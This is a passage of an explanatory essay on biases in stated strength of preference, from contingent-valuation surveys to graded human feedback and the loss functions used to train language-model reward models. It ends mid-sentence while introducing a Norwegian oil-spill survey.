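# Biases in measuring strength of preference, and what they do to graded human feedback for language models

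## What is strength of preference, and how do people ask for it?

Strength of preference is how much more someone values one option than another. Economists and survey researchers have asked people about it for decades, mostly to value things that aren't sold. Developers of language models now pay annotators to say which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and often by how much. Developers use these answers to train the model, so biases in how people report strength can affect its behavior.

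One such judgement comes from a public dataset described in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025). The prompt asks what people mean by the "nuclear family". One response explains that the term describes a married couple and their dependent children, and that it derives from the central part of an atom. The other exclaims that this is a broad topic, then gives much the same definition in a chattier way. The annotator preferred the first but probably would not have minded the second.

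A developer could record this judgement in four ways:

- A binary choice says only that the first response is better.
- A graded comparison is one label that says which response is better and by how much, for example "slightly better".
- A rating is a score for a single response, say from 1 to 5. The annotator rates both responses, and the gap between the ratings stands for the strength.
- Willingness to pay is the most money a person says they would give for a good or an improvement. Whitfill and Slocum told annotators to name the sum above which they would rather keep the money and take the worse response.

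A second pair from the same dataset shows what information each format keeps and loses. The prompt is a request for some common data structures. One response lists and explains several, and the other is only "#NAME?", the error a spreadsheet shows for a broken formula. In the table, the choices and willingness-to-pay labels come from the dataset, while the grades and ratings are invented for illustration.

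| Format | "Nuclear family" pair | "Data structures" pair |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | first is better | first is better |
| Graded comparison | first is slightly better | first is much better |
| Two ratings, 1 to 5 | 4 and 3 | 5 and 1 |
| Willingness to pay | 0.13 | 6.34 |

(The last row is not necessarily in dollars. Some annotators stated their values as multiples of one reference improvement instead.)

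The binary choices are identical, but the willingness-to-pay labels differ by a factor of almost fifty. Whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 can't show that ratio, because the nonzero gaps between them range only from 1 to 4.

Graded comparisons differ in how many grades they offer and whether they allow a tie. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues gave annotators six grades, with "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction and no option for a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a five-point version with "about the same" in the middle. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used four grades, the lowest of which was "negligibly better / unsure". That label combines a small difference with uncertainty, but an annotator can be unsure which response is better even when the choice matters a great deal. In *Preference Data*, a chapter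 of a textbook on training from human feedback, Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as additional information. Even when annotators give grades, developers have often discarded them and trained only on which response was preferred.

### Ordinal and cardinal measurement

Whether a grade is worth keeping depends on what kind of measurement it is. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. Its classic example of an ordinal scale is mineral hardness, where the numbers give an order and any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, where equal steps are equal changes in temperature and stay equal after conversion to Fahrenheit.

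Economists make the same distinction for utility, the number that stands for how much a person values an option. *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) defines an ordinal utility function as one that keeps its meaning under any transformation that preserves order, and a cardinal one as one that keeps its meaning only under a change of unit and zero point, from $u$ to $au + b$ with $a > 0$. Suppose three responses have utilities 1, 2 and 4, so the gap between the top two is twice the gap between the bottom two. Squaring the numbers gives 1, 4 and 16, which keeps the order but makes the upper gap four times the lower one. Multiplying by 10 and adding 3 gives 13, 23 and 43, which keeps both the order and the original ratio of the gaps. So ordinal data give only an order, while cardinal data also make the sizes of differences comparable.

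For much of the twentieth century, economists did without strength of preference. They had found that a theory of consumer demand needs only a ranking of the options, and choices seem to reveal only a ranking. Someone who picks coffee over tea has not shown how strongly they prefer it. Baccelli and Mongin quote the economist R. G. D. Allen, who wrote in 1935 that only introspection or "questioning others about their experiences" could support claims about intensity. Baccelli and Mongin cautiously defend the view that choices can reveal more than a ranking. Still, Allen's remark explains why people who want to know how strong a preference is so often ask the person who holds it.

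Grade labels rank preferences by strength but don't specify how much stronger "better" is than "slightly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, therefore treat grades as ordered categories whose boundaries have to be estimated from data. Many users of grades are less careful. Wang and colleagues code their six grades as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, average the three annotations that agree most, and round the result. Stevens warned that averages on an ordinal scale like this go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, though he also conceded that they often lead to fruitful results and saw no point in outlawing them.

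For graded feedback, a cardinal scale must make a difference of 4 count for twice as much as a difference of 2, whoever gives it and on whatever prompt. This is the test for every way of asking about strength of preference and for every later correction to the answers.

Strength of preference matters because training involves trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two models. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, and Model B has better style on two others. Counted as binary choices, B wins by two to one. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style 0.2, A is far better. They prove that binary data cannot settle such cases. If two developers agree about which response is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most, their annotators would produce the same binary data. Any training procedure would then give both developers the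 same model, which would be the wrong model for one of them.

Decisions under risk also require knowing strength of preference. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, give the example of an AI system that must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and another that is reliably mediocre. The right choice depends on how much worse the catastrophe is than the other two outcomes, as well as on how the three are ranked.

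Whitfill and Slocum show that the test requires scores for different prompts to share a unit, but not a zero point. Adding 10 to the score of every response to one prompt would change no decision, because the model has to give some response to that prompt anyway. We therefore need to know whether improving a poem is worth more than improving a proof, but not whether a good poem is better than a good proof.

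The test is also harder to meet in practice than in their theorem, which concerns only the developer's preference. In practice many annotators supply the labels, and they all have to use the same unit. Because annotators mostly judge on someone else's behalf, this is closer to a measurement problem than a question of whose wishes should count. Two annotators may judge a preference to be equally strong but give it different ratings.

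### Contingent valuation

Economists began asking people to express strength of preference in money because few environmental goods have a market price, yet a government comparing the costs and benefits of a dam or a park still wants a figure for them. Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price. The values are "contingent" because they depend on the scenario the interviewer describes, including what the respondent would get, who would provide it and how people would pay. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, trace the idea of using surveys to Bowen in 1943 and Ciriacy-Wantrup in 1947, who wanted to value things like the beauty of a landscape and the conservation of soil. Paul Samuelson objected in 1954 that people have a selfish reason to understate their interest in anything that everyone enjoys and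 everyone pays for. Davis was the first economist to carry out such a survey, for a 1963 Harvard dissertation on outdoor recreation in the Maine woods. His interviewer acted as a seller trying to get the highest possible bid from a visitor.

The survey method known as contingent valuation became famous after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and released 11 million gallons of crude oil. Some of the harm from a spill is fairly easy to price. Fishermen's losses, for example, are roughly the missing catch times the price of fish, as Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) note in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*. But people who never visit a coast may still value its existence, and in 1989 a US court held that losses of this "passive-use value" could be compensated too. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) explain in *Contingent Valuation and Lost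 Passive Use* that passive use doesn't show up in people's behaviour, so the only way to measure its value was to ask them. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency responsible for the damage rules, asked a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether such surveys were reliable enough. The panel described several ways to put the question: asking for the most people would pay, trying a series of prices, or holding a mock referendum in which people vote yes or no at a stated cost. It concluded that the surveys could yield useful information if they followed strict guidelines. The OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, counts thousands of studies since, but also quotes the economist Jerry Hausman, who in 2012 still thought the technique "hopeless".

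### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry model

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they need a score for every response it tries, but there are far too many responses for people to read. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem with simulated robots and video games. They asked people to compare pairs of clips one to two seconds long, fitted a model to the answers, and used that model's output as the score. They asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some of the tasks. Developers now do the same with text, using human judgements to train a reward model, which gives each response a score that guides the language model's training.

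Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two hang together, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. In the version with which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) begins, every response has a positive number $p$, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. With values of 3 and 1, A wins three times out of four. Writing each $p$ as $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, turns this into

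$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so that the chance of preferring one response rises with the difference in reward, along a logistic curve. A difference of 0 means even odds, 1 means about 73%, 2 about 88% and 4 about 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the rewards until the choices that annotators actually made are as probable as possible. Only differences in reward enter the formula, which is one reason why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. The differences need care as well. They look cardinal, but they come from how reliably people choose one response over the other. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would choose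 a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with one, and nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Under the model the two improvements would get about the same difference in reward.

### Three biases in reported strength

Asking people directly for strength avoids that problem but introduces others, three of which recur throughout the survey literature. Scope insensitivity occurs when the value people state rises too little, or not at all, with the amount of the thing valued. For example, someone who gives five dollars to help one stray dog may also give five to a shelter with fifty. Scale-use heterogeneity means that people express the same judgement with different numbers or categories, as when two friends enjoy a dinner equally but one gives the restaurant three stars and the other five. Anchoring occurs when a person's answer shifts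 towards a number or default they have just considered. A coat may seem worth more to a shopper who has seen a crossed-out price of 300 dollars than to one who has seen 120.

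## What does a grade change in training, and what does a wrong grade do?

Biased grades can distort a reward model only if training uses the grades. Plain Bradley-Terry training doesn't use them, so an annotator who calls everything "much better" has no more influence than one who calls everything "slightly better". A developer worried about biases in reported strength could therefore discard the grades, as many already do, although a theorem provides the main argument against doing so.

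### Why binary choices are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm can always find the model the developer prefers if it receives only binary choices between responses, no matter how many.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 and Model 2 give the same responses except to a medical question, where Model 1 is better, and to a request for a poem, where Model 2 is better. One developer values the better medical answer at, say, 10 and the better poem at 1, so she prefers Model 1. Another developer, who runs a poetry site, values them the other way round, so he prefers Model 2. Accurate annotators would record the same choices for both developers, so any algorithm would return the wrong model for one of them. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because the two datasets would still be identical.

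Binary choices are still enough to find the best model if one model is better on every prompt. They can fail when improving some responses means worsening others, which seems to be common. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a run of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. Training was making trade-offs between prompts without any data on which ones were worthwhile.

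By the same argument, grades reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose both developers would call both improvements "much better", but one values them at 30 and 10 and the other at 10 and 30. Their graded data would be identical too. Whitfill and Slocum prove that enough stated numbers do remove the problem, but their proof assumes that each number equals the true difference in value, which may not hold if reports of strength are biased.

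Defenders of binary data can reply that the theorem assumes one fixed choice per pair, while real annotators are inconsistent. How often people choose each response may indicate the strength of preference that individual choices leave out. If 60% of people choose one response over another, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward difference of 0.4, and if 95% do, it gives 2.9.

Whitfill and Slocum object that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, and a single choice can't show whether people would prefer the chosen response 60% or 95% of the time. The objection is only partly convincing, because a reward model learns from many pairs. If a thousand pairs each compare a polite answer with a curt one, the model can estimate how often people choose politeness even though nobody judged the same pair twice. That estimate describes a kind of pair, and its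 accuracy is limited by how well the model identifies similar pairs.

Their other objection, that people reject trivial and grave flaws almost equally often, is more serious. A choice frequency of 99% implies a reward difference of 4.6, and one of 99.9% implies 6.9. Distinguishing the two frequencies would take thousands of comparisons, and the gap might only reflect how often annotators press the wrong button. Choice frequencies can even rank a trivial flaw as worse than a grave one. If a medical error is so subtle that only 60% of annotators choose the safe advice, the inferred reward difference is less than a tenth of that for an obvious typo that 99% reject. Choice frequencies measure how reliably people notice a difference and agree about it. An annotator who notices the medical error can report how much it matters only if the label records strength of preference.

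### How each loss uses the grade

Training a reward model means adjusting it to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model's scores fit the labels badly. Write $\Delta$ for the score of the response the annotator chose minus the score of the other one, and $\sigma$ for the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. With binary labels the loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{binary}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

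The gradient of the loss determines how hard a training step pushes the two scores apart. Here the push is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the scores. It is 0.50 when the gap is 0, 0.27 when the gap is 1 and 0.05 when the gap is 3. The grade doesn't appear in the formula, so it has no effect on the push.

For *Llama 2*, Meta subtracted a margin $m$ that depends on the grade:

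$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$$

Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure", and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Training subtracts the margin from the gap, and so treats the gap as smaller than it is. With the larger set and a gap of 1, the push is 0.50 for "slightly better" and 0.88 for "significantly better". The developer has to choose the margins by hand, in units of reward that have no meaning before training. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment from the Perspective of Reward Design* (2025) lists UltraRM as another reward model with margins. The survey's formula scales the margin by an extra coefficient, which the developer also has to choose.

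Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset than HelpSteer3, instead multiplied the whole loss by the grade, coded 1, 2 or 3:

$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

Scaling the loss by the grade is like including a "much better" pair three times in the data. At a gap of 1, raising the grade from 1 to 3 raises the push from 0.27 to 0.81. Wang and colleagues argue that the margin loss penalizes a reward model too much when it ranks a pair correctly but with a small gap. If the grade is 3 and the model scores the preferred response higher by 1, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model instead scores the preferred response lower by 3, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15.

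Soft labels turn the grade into a probability $p$ that the chosen response really is better:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Afsharrad and colleagues trace this use of grades to Apple's language models. In their example, four grades are assigned probabilities of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Training moves the gap towards $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the grade's probability. This target is 2.9 for a probability of 0.95 and 1.1 for 0.75. If the gap is already larger than the target, training shrinks it.

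What a soft label measures depends on how its probability is defined. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Their theory then requires only that annotators' labels are right on average, even if each individual guess is poor. But a label defined this way estimates how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it. Nearly everyone prefers the text without the typo, so an accurate annotator would have to give it the top grade. These labels make choice frequencies less noisy, but they are no better than choice frequencies for separating typos from dangerous advice.

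Afsharrad and colleagues avoid assigning numbers to grades by hand. They treat each grade as an interval of reward gaps and learn the boundaries, or thresholds, along with the reward model. For a grade whose interval runs from $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{ordinal}} = -\log\left[\sigma(b-\Delta)-\sigma(a-\Delta)\right]$$

Suppose the learned thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as about equal, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as "slightly better", one from 1.5 to 3 as "better", and anything above 3 as "significantly better". For a "slightly better" pair, training moves the gap towards 1, the middle of the interval. The top grade has no upper boundary, so the formula reduces to $-\log\sigma(\Delta-3)$, the margin loss with a margin learned from data. A second version of the method sums a penalty over every threshold the gap is on the wrong side of.

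Afsharrad and colleagues prove that when a reward model learns its thresholds and fits every grade correctly, scaling up all its scores and thresholds by the same factor always lowers the loss, so training can increase them without limit. Their paper adds a penalty on large thresholds to prevent this. The unit of reward therefore depends on both the strength of the penalty and the noise the model assumes in people's grades.

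Finally, Whitfill and Slocum train directly on the number $w$ that an annotator states:

$$L_{\text{squared}} = (\Delta - w)^2$$

The push is $2(w-\Delta)$, which is zero when the gap $\Delta$ equals the stated number $w$. Unlike the others, it has no upper limit. Squared error also works with ratings. Wang and colleagues used it to train reward models to predict the rating of each response.

The table compares the losses on a simple example. The first two columns of numbers give the push at a gap of 1. The last two give the gap at which training would settle if nine in ten annotators chose response A and the rest chose B, all with the same grade. The margins, weights and stated numbers are 1 and 3, the soft labels are 0.75 and 0.95, and the thresholds are those given above.

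| Loss | Push, "slightly better" | Push, "significantly better" | Final gap, "slightly better" | Final gap, "significantly better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.27 | 0.27 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Margin | 0.50 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| Scaled | 0.27 | 0.81 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Soft labels | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Ordinal regression | 0 | 0.88 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Squared error | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

(Pushes are comparable within a row but not between rows, since a developer can make any of them larger by taking bigger training steps.)

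The scaled loss produces larger gradients on strong preferences but settles at the same gap as the binary loss, because multiplying the votes on both sides by three doesn't change the balance between them. In practice developers stop early, often after one pass through the data, so the larger gradients probably still leave larger gaps on strongly graded pairs. How much larger depends on when training stops. Only squared error settles at gaps proportional to the numbers the annotators gave, as a cardinal scale requires.

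The scaled loss is better at settling disagreements. Suppose three annotators call A slightly better and a fourth calls B significantly better. The scaled loss balances the four judgements and gives a final gap of 0, as squared error does. The binary loss gives a gap of 1.1 in favour of A. The margin loss gives 1.7, so using the grades makes the strongly held minority view count for even less. The fourth judgement's push on the gap was already close to its maximum, so its large margin adds little, while the small margins of the other three increase their push.

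### Which errors reach the reward model

An annotator can choose the wrong response, share a distortion with all the other annotators, or use the grades in their own way. The losses differ in which of these errors affect the trained model.

| Loss | Wrong choice | Distortion shared by all annotators | Personal use of the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | passes | no effect | no effect |
| Margin | passes | passes | passes |
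| Scaled | passes, multiplied by the grade | passes | passes |
| Soft labels | passes | passes | passes |
| Ordinal regression | passes | mostly absorbed, if it is the same on every prompt | passes |
| Squared error | passes, without limit | passes, unless it only changes the unit | passes |

No loss protects against a wrong choice, but some increase its effect. Suppose a reward model correctly scores A 3 points above B, and an annotator mistakenly calls B significantly better. The push in the wrong direction is 0.95 under the binary loss, 1.00 under the margin loss, 2.86 under the scaled loss and 12 under squared error. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect the scaled loss to be more robust to mistakes, because people make more of them on slight differences, which it weights least. Meta's annotators agreed more often about pairs that differed more, which supports this. The weighting wouldn't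 help with an annotator who mixes up the two responses and then grades with confidence.

Shared distortions matter most for trade-offs between prompts. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, correcting a medical error is worth 100 and an improvement in style 0.2, so it should take more than 500 improvements in style to outweigh the correction. If annotators call the correction "much better" and each improvement in style "slightly better", and training treats these grades as 3 and 1, then four improvements in style outweigh it. This happens even if the annotators judge every case correctly, because the scale is too narrow to record the difference in value. Annotators who could state any number but gave answers that barely grew with the stakes would produce the same error.

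Other shared distortions are less harmful. If everyone doubled their stated numbers, training with squared error would only change the unit of the rewards. If everyone graded one step too high, ordinal regression could learn lower thresholds and leave the rewards unchanged. But learned thresholds cannot correct a distortion that varies from prompt to prompt, or separate a serious flaw from a catastrophic one if both get the top grade. Under the scaled loss, grading one step too high would change weights of 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 3 and 3, so the strongest preferences would count only one and a half times as much as the weakest, instead of three times.

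No loss that uses the grade corrects for differences in how annotators use the scale. If one annotator writes "much better" where her colleagues write "slightly better", the scaled loss gives each of her judgements three times the weight of theirs. If she also labels most of the programming prompts, the reward model will learn to treat programming as more important. Afsharrad and colleagues' ordinal regression doesn't prevent this, because it fits one set of thresholds for all annotators. A developer would need to correct for each annotator separately, for example by dividing each annotator's values by their standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do.

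Afsharrad and colleagues tested robustness to what they call "systematic" errors in grades. They moved grades in the training data one step up or down, with equal probability, and measured the result on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with a known better response. Even when they moved every grade, the average score was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for clean data. They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases, but the errors they introduced had no common direction and cancelled out on average. The test shows that a reward model can tolerate imprecise grades, but it doesn't show what happens when one or all annotators consistently exaggerate.

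A second test in the same paper replaced labels with random ones, which often reversed the preference. The score fell to 0.757 with half the labels replaced and to 0.532, close to guessing, with all of them replaced. Moving a grade by one step can turn a slight preference into a tie, but never into the opposite preference. Getting the choice right therefore matters far more on this benchmark than getting the grade right, though the benchmark tests only the choice.

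Developers can also discard the sizes of rewards later, when they train the language model. *GOPO* (2026) describes a method that trains the model on the ranking of its responses by reward, "bypassing the need to trust reward magnitudes". This would keep distorted gaps in reward between responses to a prompt from affecting the model, but it would also discard the information in accurate gaps.

### Have grades helped?

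Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks like RewardBench, which measure how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. These benchmarks don't measure the size of the gap or weight pairs by what is at stake. They can show whether grades help a reward model learn which response is better, but the theorem is about trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum's own experiments, which used money instead of grades, are an exception because some of them weighted prompts by importance.

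For Llama 2, Meta trained otherwise similar reward models with and without margins. Average accuracy on its helpfulness test was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. The gain was greatest on "significantly better" pairs, where accuracy rose from 79.1% to 80.4% with the small margins and 80.7% with the large ones. On the closest pairs, the large margins lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 54.3%. The margins also pushed scores towards two clusters, one high and one low, and the large margins did this more strongly. Meta noted that this could affect later reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards.

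Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because of "diminishing improvements after data scaling", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The paper gives no figures for the comparison, but a gain of half a percentage point may well disappear with more data. Annotators still chose among four grades, and Meta trained only on pairs graded "significantly better" or "better". This is equivalent to a scaled loss with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. An annotator who rarely goes above "slightly better" would have almost no influence on such a model, even if their choices were excellent. Liu and colleagues criticize the practice for wasting labels that annotators spent time on.

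*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) suggests why margins might add so little. Its experiments used a calculated preference strength to set the margins. On pairs with strong preferences, margins alone brought only minor gains because the differences in those pairs were already large. Combining margins with soft labels worked better, and the soft labels seemed to keep the reward model from fitting the easy pairs too quickly. Adding margins to all the data improved the model, so some of the benefit may come from pairs with smaller margins.

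The most careful comparison of losses is in HelpSteer2-Preference. Annotators rated both responses to a prompt from 1 to 5 and then graded the preference between them, so Wang and colleagues could compare ratings and grades on the same responses. They trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
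| Binary loss | 91.5 |
| Margin loss | 91.5 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |

When training started from the model trained on ratings, the binary loss gave a score of 92.7, the margin loss 93.0 and the scaled loss 93.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that using all the information in the labels, including strength, matters more than the choice between ratings and comparisons.

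That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. For each method, Wang and colleagues reported the saved version of the model with the highest RewardBench score, so they used the same benchmark to select the models and to compare them. The differences between methods are also about as large as the effect of cleaning the data. Before training, they kept the three most similar grades for each pair, discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those three were far apart, and discarded another 22% on which the average rounded to zero. Keeping the 10% lowered the best of the three methods' scores from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the grades for each pair lowered it to 92.3. The comparison therefore shows what a scaled loss can do with grades on which people largely agree. Raw grades are much noisier, with agreement between annotators at 0.49 before the cleaning and 0.88 after it, where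 1 is perfect agreement.

When Wang and colleagues used the same three losses to train language models directly, the advantage almost disappeared. On Arena Hard, which compares a model's responses to difficult prompts with another model's, the binary, margin and scaled versions of DPO scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Wang and colleagues describe the scaled version as the best, but these differences are too small to distinguish the three.

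Liu and colleagues found larger gains under ideal conditions. They treated a strong reward model's preferences as the true ones and used them to generate labels at different levels of detail. A small Llama model scored 76.7% on RewardBench when trained on binary labels, 80.2% with three levels, and 81.0% with five. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, however, five levels gained less than half a percentage point over two. The simulated labels were designed to be right on average, so they contained none of the biases that people bring to grading. The result is better read as an estimate of what undistorted grades could add than as evidence about human grades.

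Afsharrad and colleagues compared learned thresholds with the older losses on human grades from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, using three language models and two benchmarks, for twelve comparisons in all. Their best method, which requires "A is much better" and "B is much better" to have mirror-image thresholds, had the highest average in seven. The margin loss, the scaled loss or soft labels came first in four, and the version that penalizes every misplaced threshold came first in one. Some of the differences were small, such as 0.676 against 0.673, and each result appears to come from a single training run. Learned thresholds look like a good default, but not clearly better than a simple weight.

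These twelve comparisons don't include a model trained on binary labels, so they can't show whether using grades is better than discarding them. A separate test on RewardBench makes that comparison for one language model. The binary version scored the worse response higher in 433 cases, compared with 282 for the version with learned thresholds. The average size of these errors also fell, from 3.8 to 0.5, but the drop in their number is more informative. The size of an error depends on the scale of each model's scores, and only the second version has a penalty on thresholds, which keeps its scores small.

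The same paper also tests directly whether reward gaps reflect strength of preference, by predicting the grades on 448 unseen pairs. The model with learned thresholds predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. The model trained with the margin loss, with thresholds fitted after training, did so 16.1% and 48.7% of the time. Random guessing among the seven levels would be exactly right about 14% of the time. A reward model trained with hand-picked margins can therefore rank responses reasonably well while its reward gaps carry little information about how strongly people said they preferred one response to the other.

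## Do stated values grow with the size of what is valued?

We can use stated numbers to settle trade-offs between prompts only if the numbers grow with what is at stake. Economists have tested this mostly with environmental goods, whose size is easy to vary. Researchers usually split respondents randomly into two groups, describe a small version of a good to one and a larger version to the other, and compare the groups' average willingness to pay. Each respondent sees only one version, so nobody can adjust one answer to fit another.

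### The main experiments

In the best-known example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The researchers told one group that 2,000 birds died each year, another group 20,000 and a third 200,000. According to Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, the three groups offered an average of $80, $78 and $88.

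Kahneman and colleagues collect similar results for other goods. Residents of four western US states offered 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect just one. British respondents offered 29% more for a road safety programme when it prevented three times as many non-fatal injuries. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, the risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, while the average payment to reduce it rose fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

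To compare these results, we need a measure that takes account of how much the size changed. The scope elasticity is roughly the percentage by which stated value rises when the size rises by 1%. For large changes, one way to calculate it is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln(W_2/W_1)}{\ln(Q_2/Q_1)}$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the two sizes and $W_1$ and $W_2$ the average payments. An elasticity of 1 means that payment grows in proportion to size, and 0 means that it doesn't grow at all.

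| Good | Size of the larger version | Stated value of the larger version | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 times | 1.10 times | 0.02 |
| Wilderness areas | 57 times | 1.28 times | 0.06 |
| Drinking water | about 600 times | 4.03 times | 0.22 |
| Road injuries | 3 times | 1.29 times | 0.23 |

At an elasticity of 0.02, saving twice as many birds raises the payment by about 1.4%. At 0.22, doubling the risk raises the payment by about 16%, and the risk would have to grow about 24-fold to double the payment. The payment rose by almost the same percentage in the wilderness and road studies, but the change in size was much smaller in the road study.

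The two lowest figures are less certain than they look. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that the bird questionnaire also described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. A shopper who looked at the percentages would have seen three small numbers. Still, the median offer was $25 in all three groups, and Carson counts the study as evidence of insensitivity.

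Schkade and Payne later used the same bird questionnaire with about thirty people per group, who thought aloud as they answered. The averages were $84, $62 and $122, or $54, $62 and $88 without two people who offered $1,000 or more. The second set gives an elasticity of 0.11, which is higher than in the shopping malls but still far from proportional.

The wilderness result depends on which survey one uses. Carson cites another survey, by Peter Diamond and colleagues, in which people offered an average of $28.54 to protect one area and $78.90 to protect all 57. That is 176% more, compared with 28% in the other survey. The elasticity is 0.25 if size means the number of areas, but 0.44 if it means acreage, because the single area contained about a tenth of the land. When people do respond to size, it isn't always clear which measure of size they have in mind.

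These results bear on three separate questions, and much of the argument between critics and defenders of contingent valuation comes from running them together:

- Do people state any more for the larger version?
- Is the increase large enough?
- Do the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole?

### Is there any response to scope?

Carson's review lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups stated significantly different values for different versions of a good. These goods range from Norwegian forests to waiting times in the British health service. He finds only a handful of clear failures to show such a difference. He attributes them to small samples, poor descriptions, doubts about whether a programme would deliver, and interviews by telephone or in shopping malls, where people have little reason to concentrate. In his view, insensitivity to scope is a fault that good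 survey design can usually avoid.

A later count was much less favourable. *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2012) reviewed the studies that had tested for sensitivity to scope. According to *They doth protest too much, methinks* (Whitehead, 2024), little more than a third of them passed, and the rest failed or gave mixed results.

Part of the disagreement is about how to classify studies with mixed results. Carson's list includes studies that found one difference but missed another. In a survey about Kentucky horse farms, for example, people valued preserving all the farms less than preserving three quarters of them. Desvousges and colleagues put studies with both significant and insignificant results in the mixed category. Whitehead objects that this penalizes researchers for being open. One of his own papers counted as mixed because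 it reported several analyses. Another counted as a pass only because a journal had made him cut all but one analysis.

Passing a scope test doesn't establish much. Even the 10% increase in the bird study would be statistically significant with enough respondents, and a doubling might not be if there were too few. The NOAA panel made scope tests a condition of reliability in 1993, but clarified a year later that a purely statistical test depends "foolishly" on the sample size. The panel wanted to rule out estimates that were "implausibly unresponsive" to the size of the damage.

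### Is the response large enough?

Economic theory sets only loose limits on how much stated values should grow with size, so it is hard to say what response is plausible. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) cites a proof by Amiran and Hagen that ordinary preferences are compatible with elasticities anywhere between 0 and 1. Because the theory doesn't supply a threshold, researchers have had to choose their own. *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Whitehead, 2016) argues for judging whether a response is economically as well as statistically significant, and treats an elasticity clearly above zero as plausible. Burrows and colleagues suggested a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5 in a 2017 study, but Whitehead has since called a cutoff of 0.2 questionable.

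Lopes and Kipperberg tested scope themselves in a survey about oil spills in the Lofoten Islands of Arctic Norway. They asked 1,400 Norwegians to vote on a tax increase that would prevent a spill, and varied both the tax and the size of the spill. After excluding about a quarter of the respondents, mainly because of the reasons they gave for their votes, they estimated how much the average household would pay each year:

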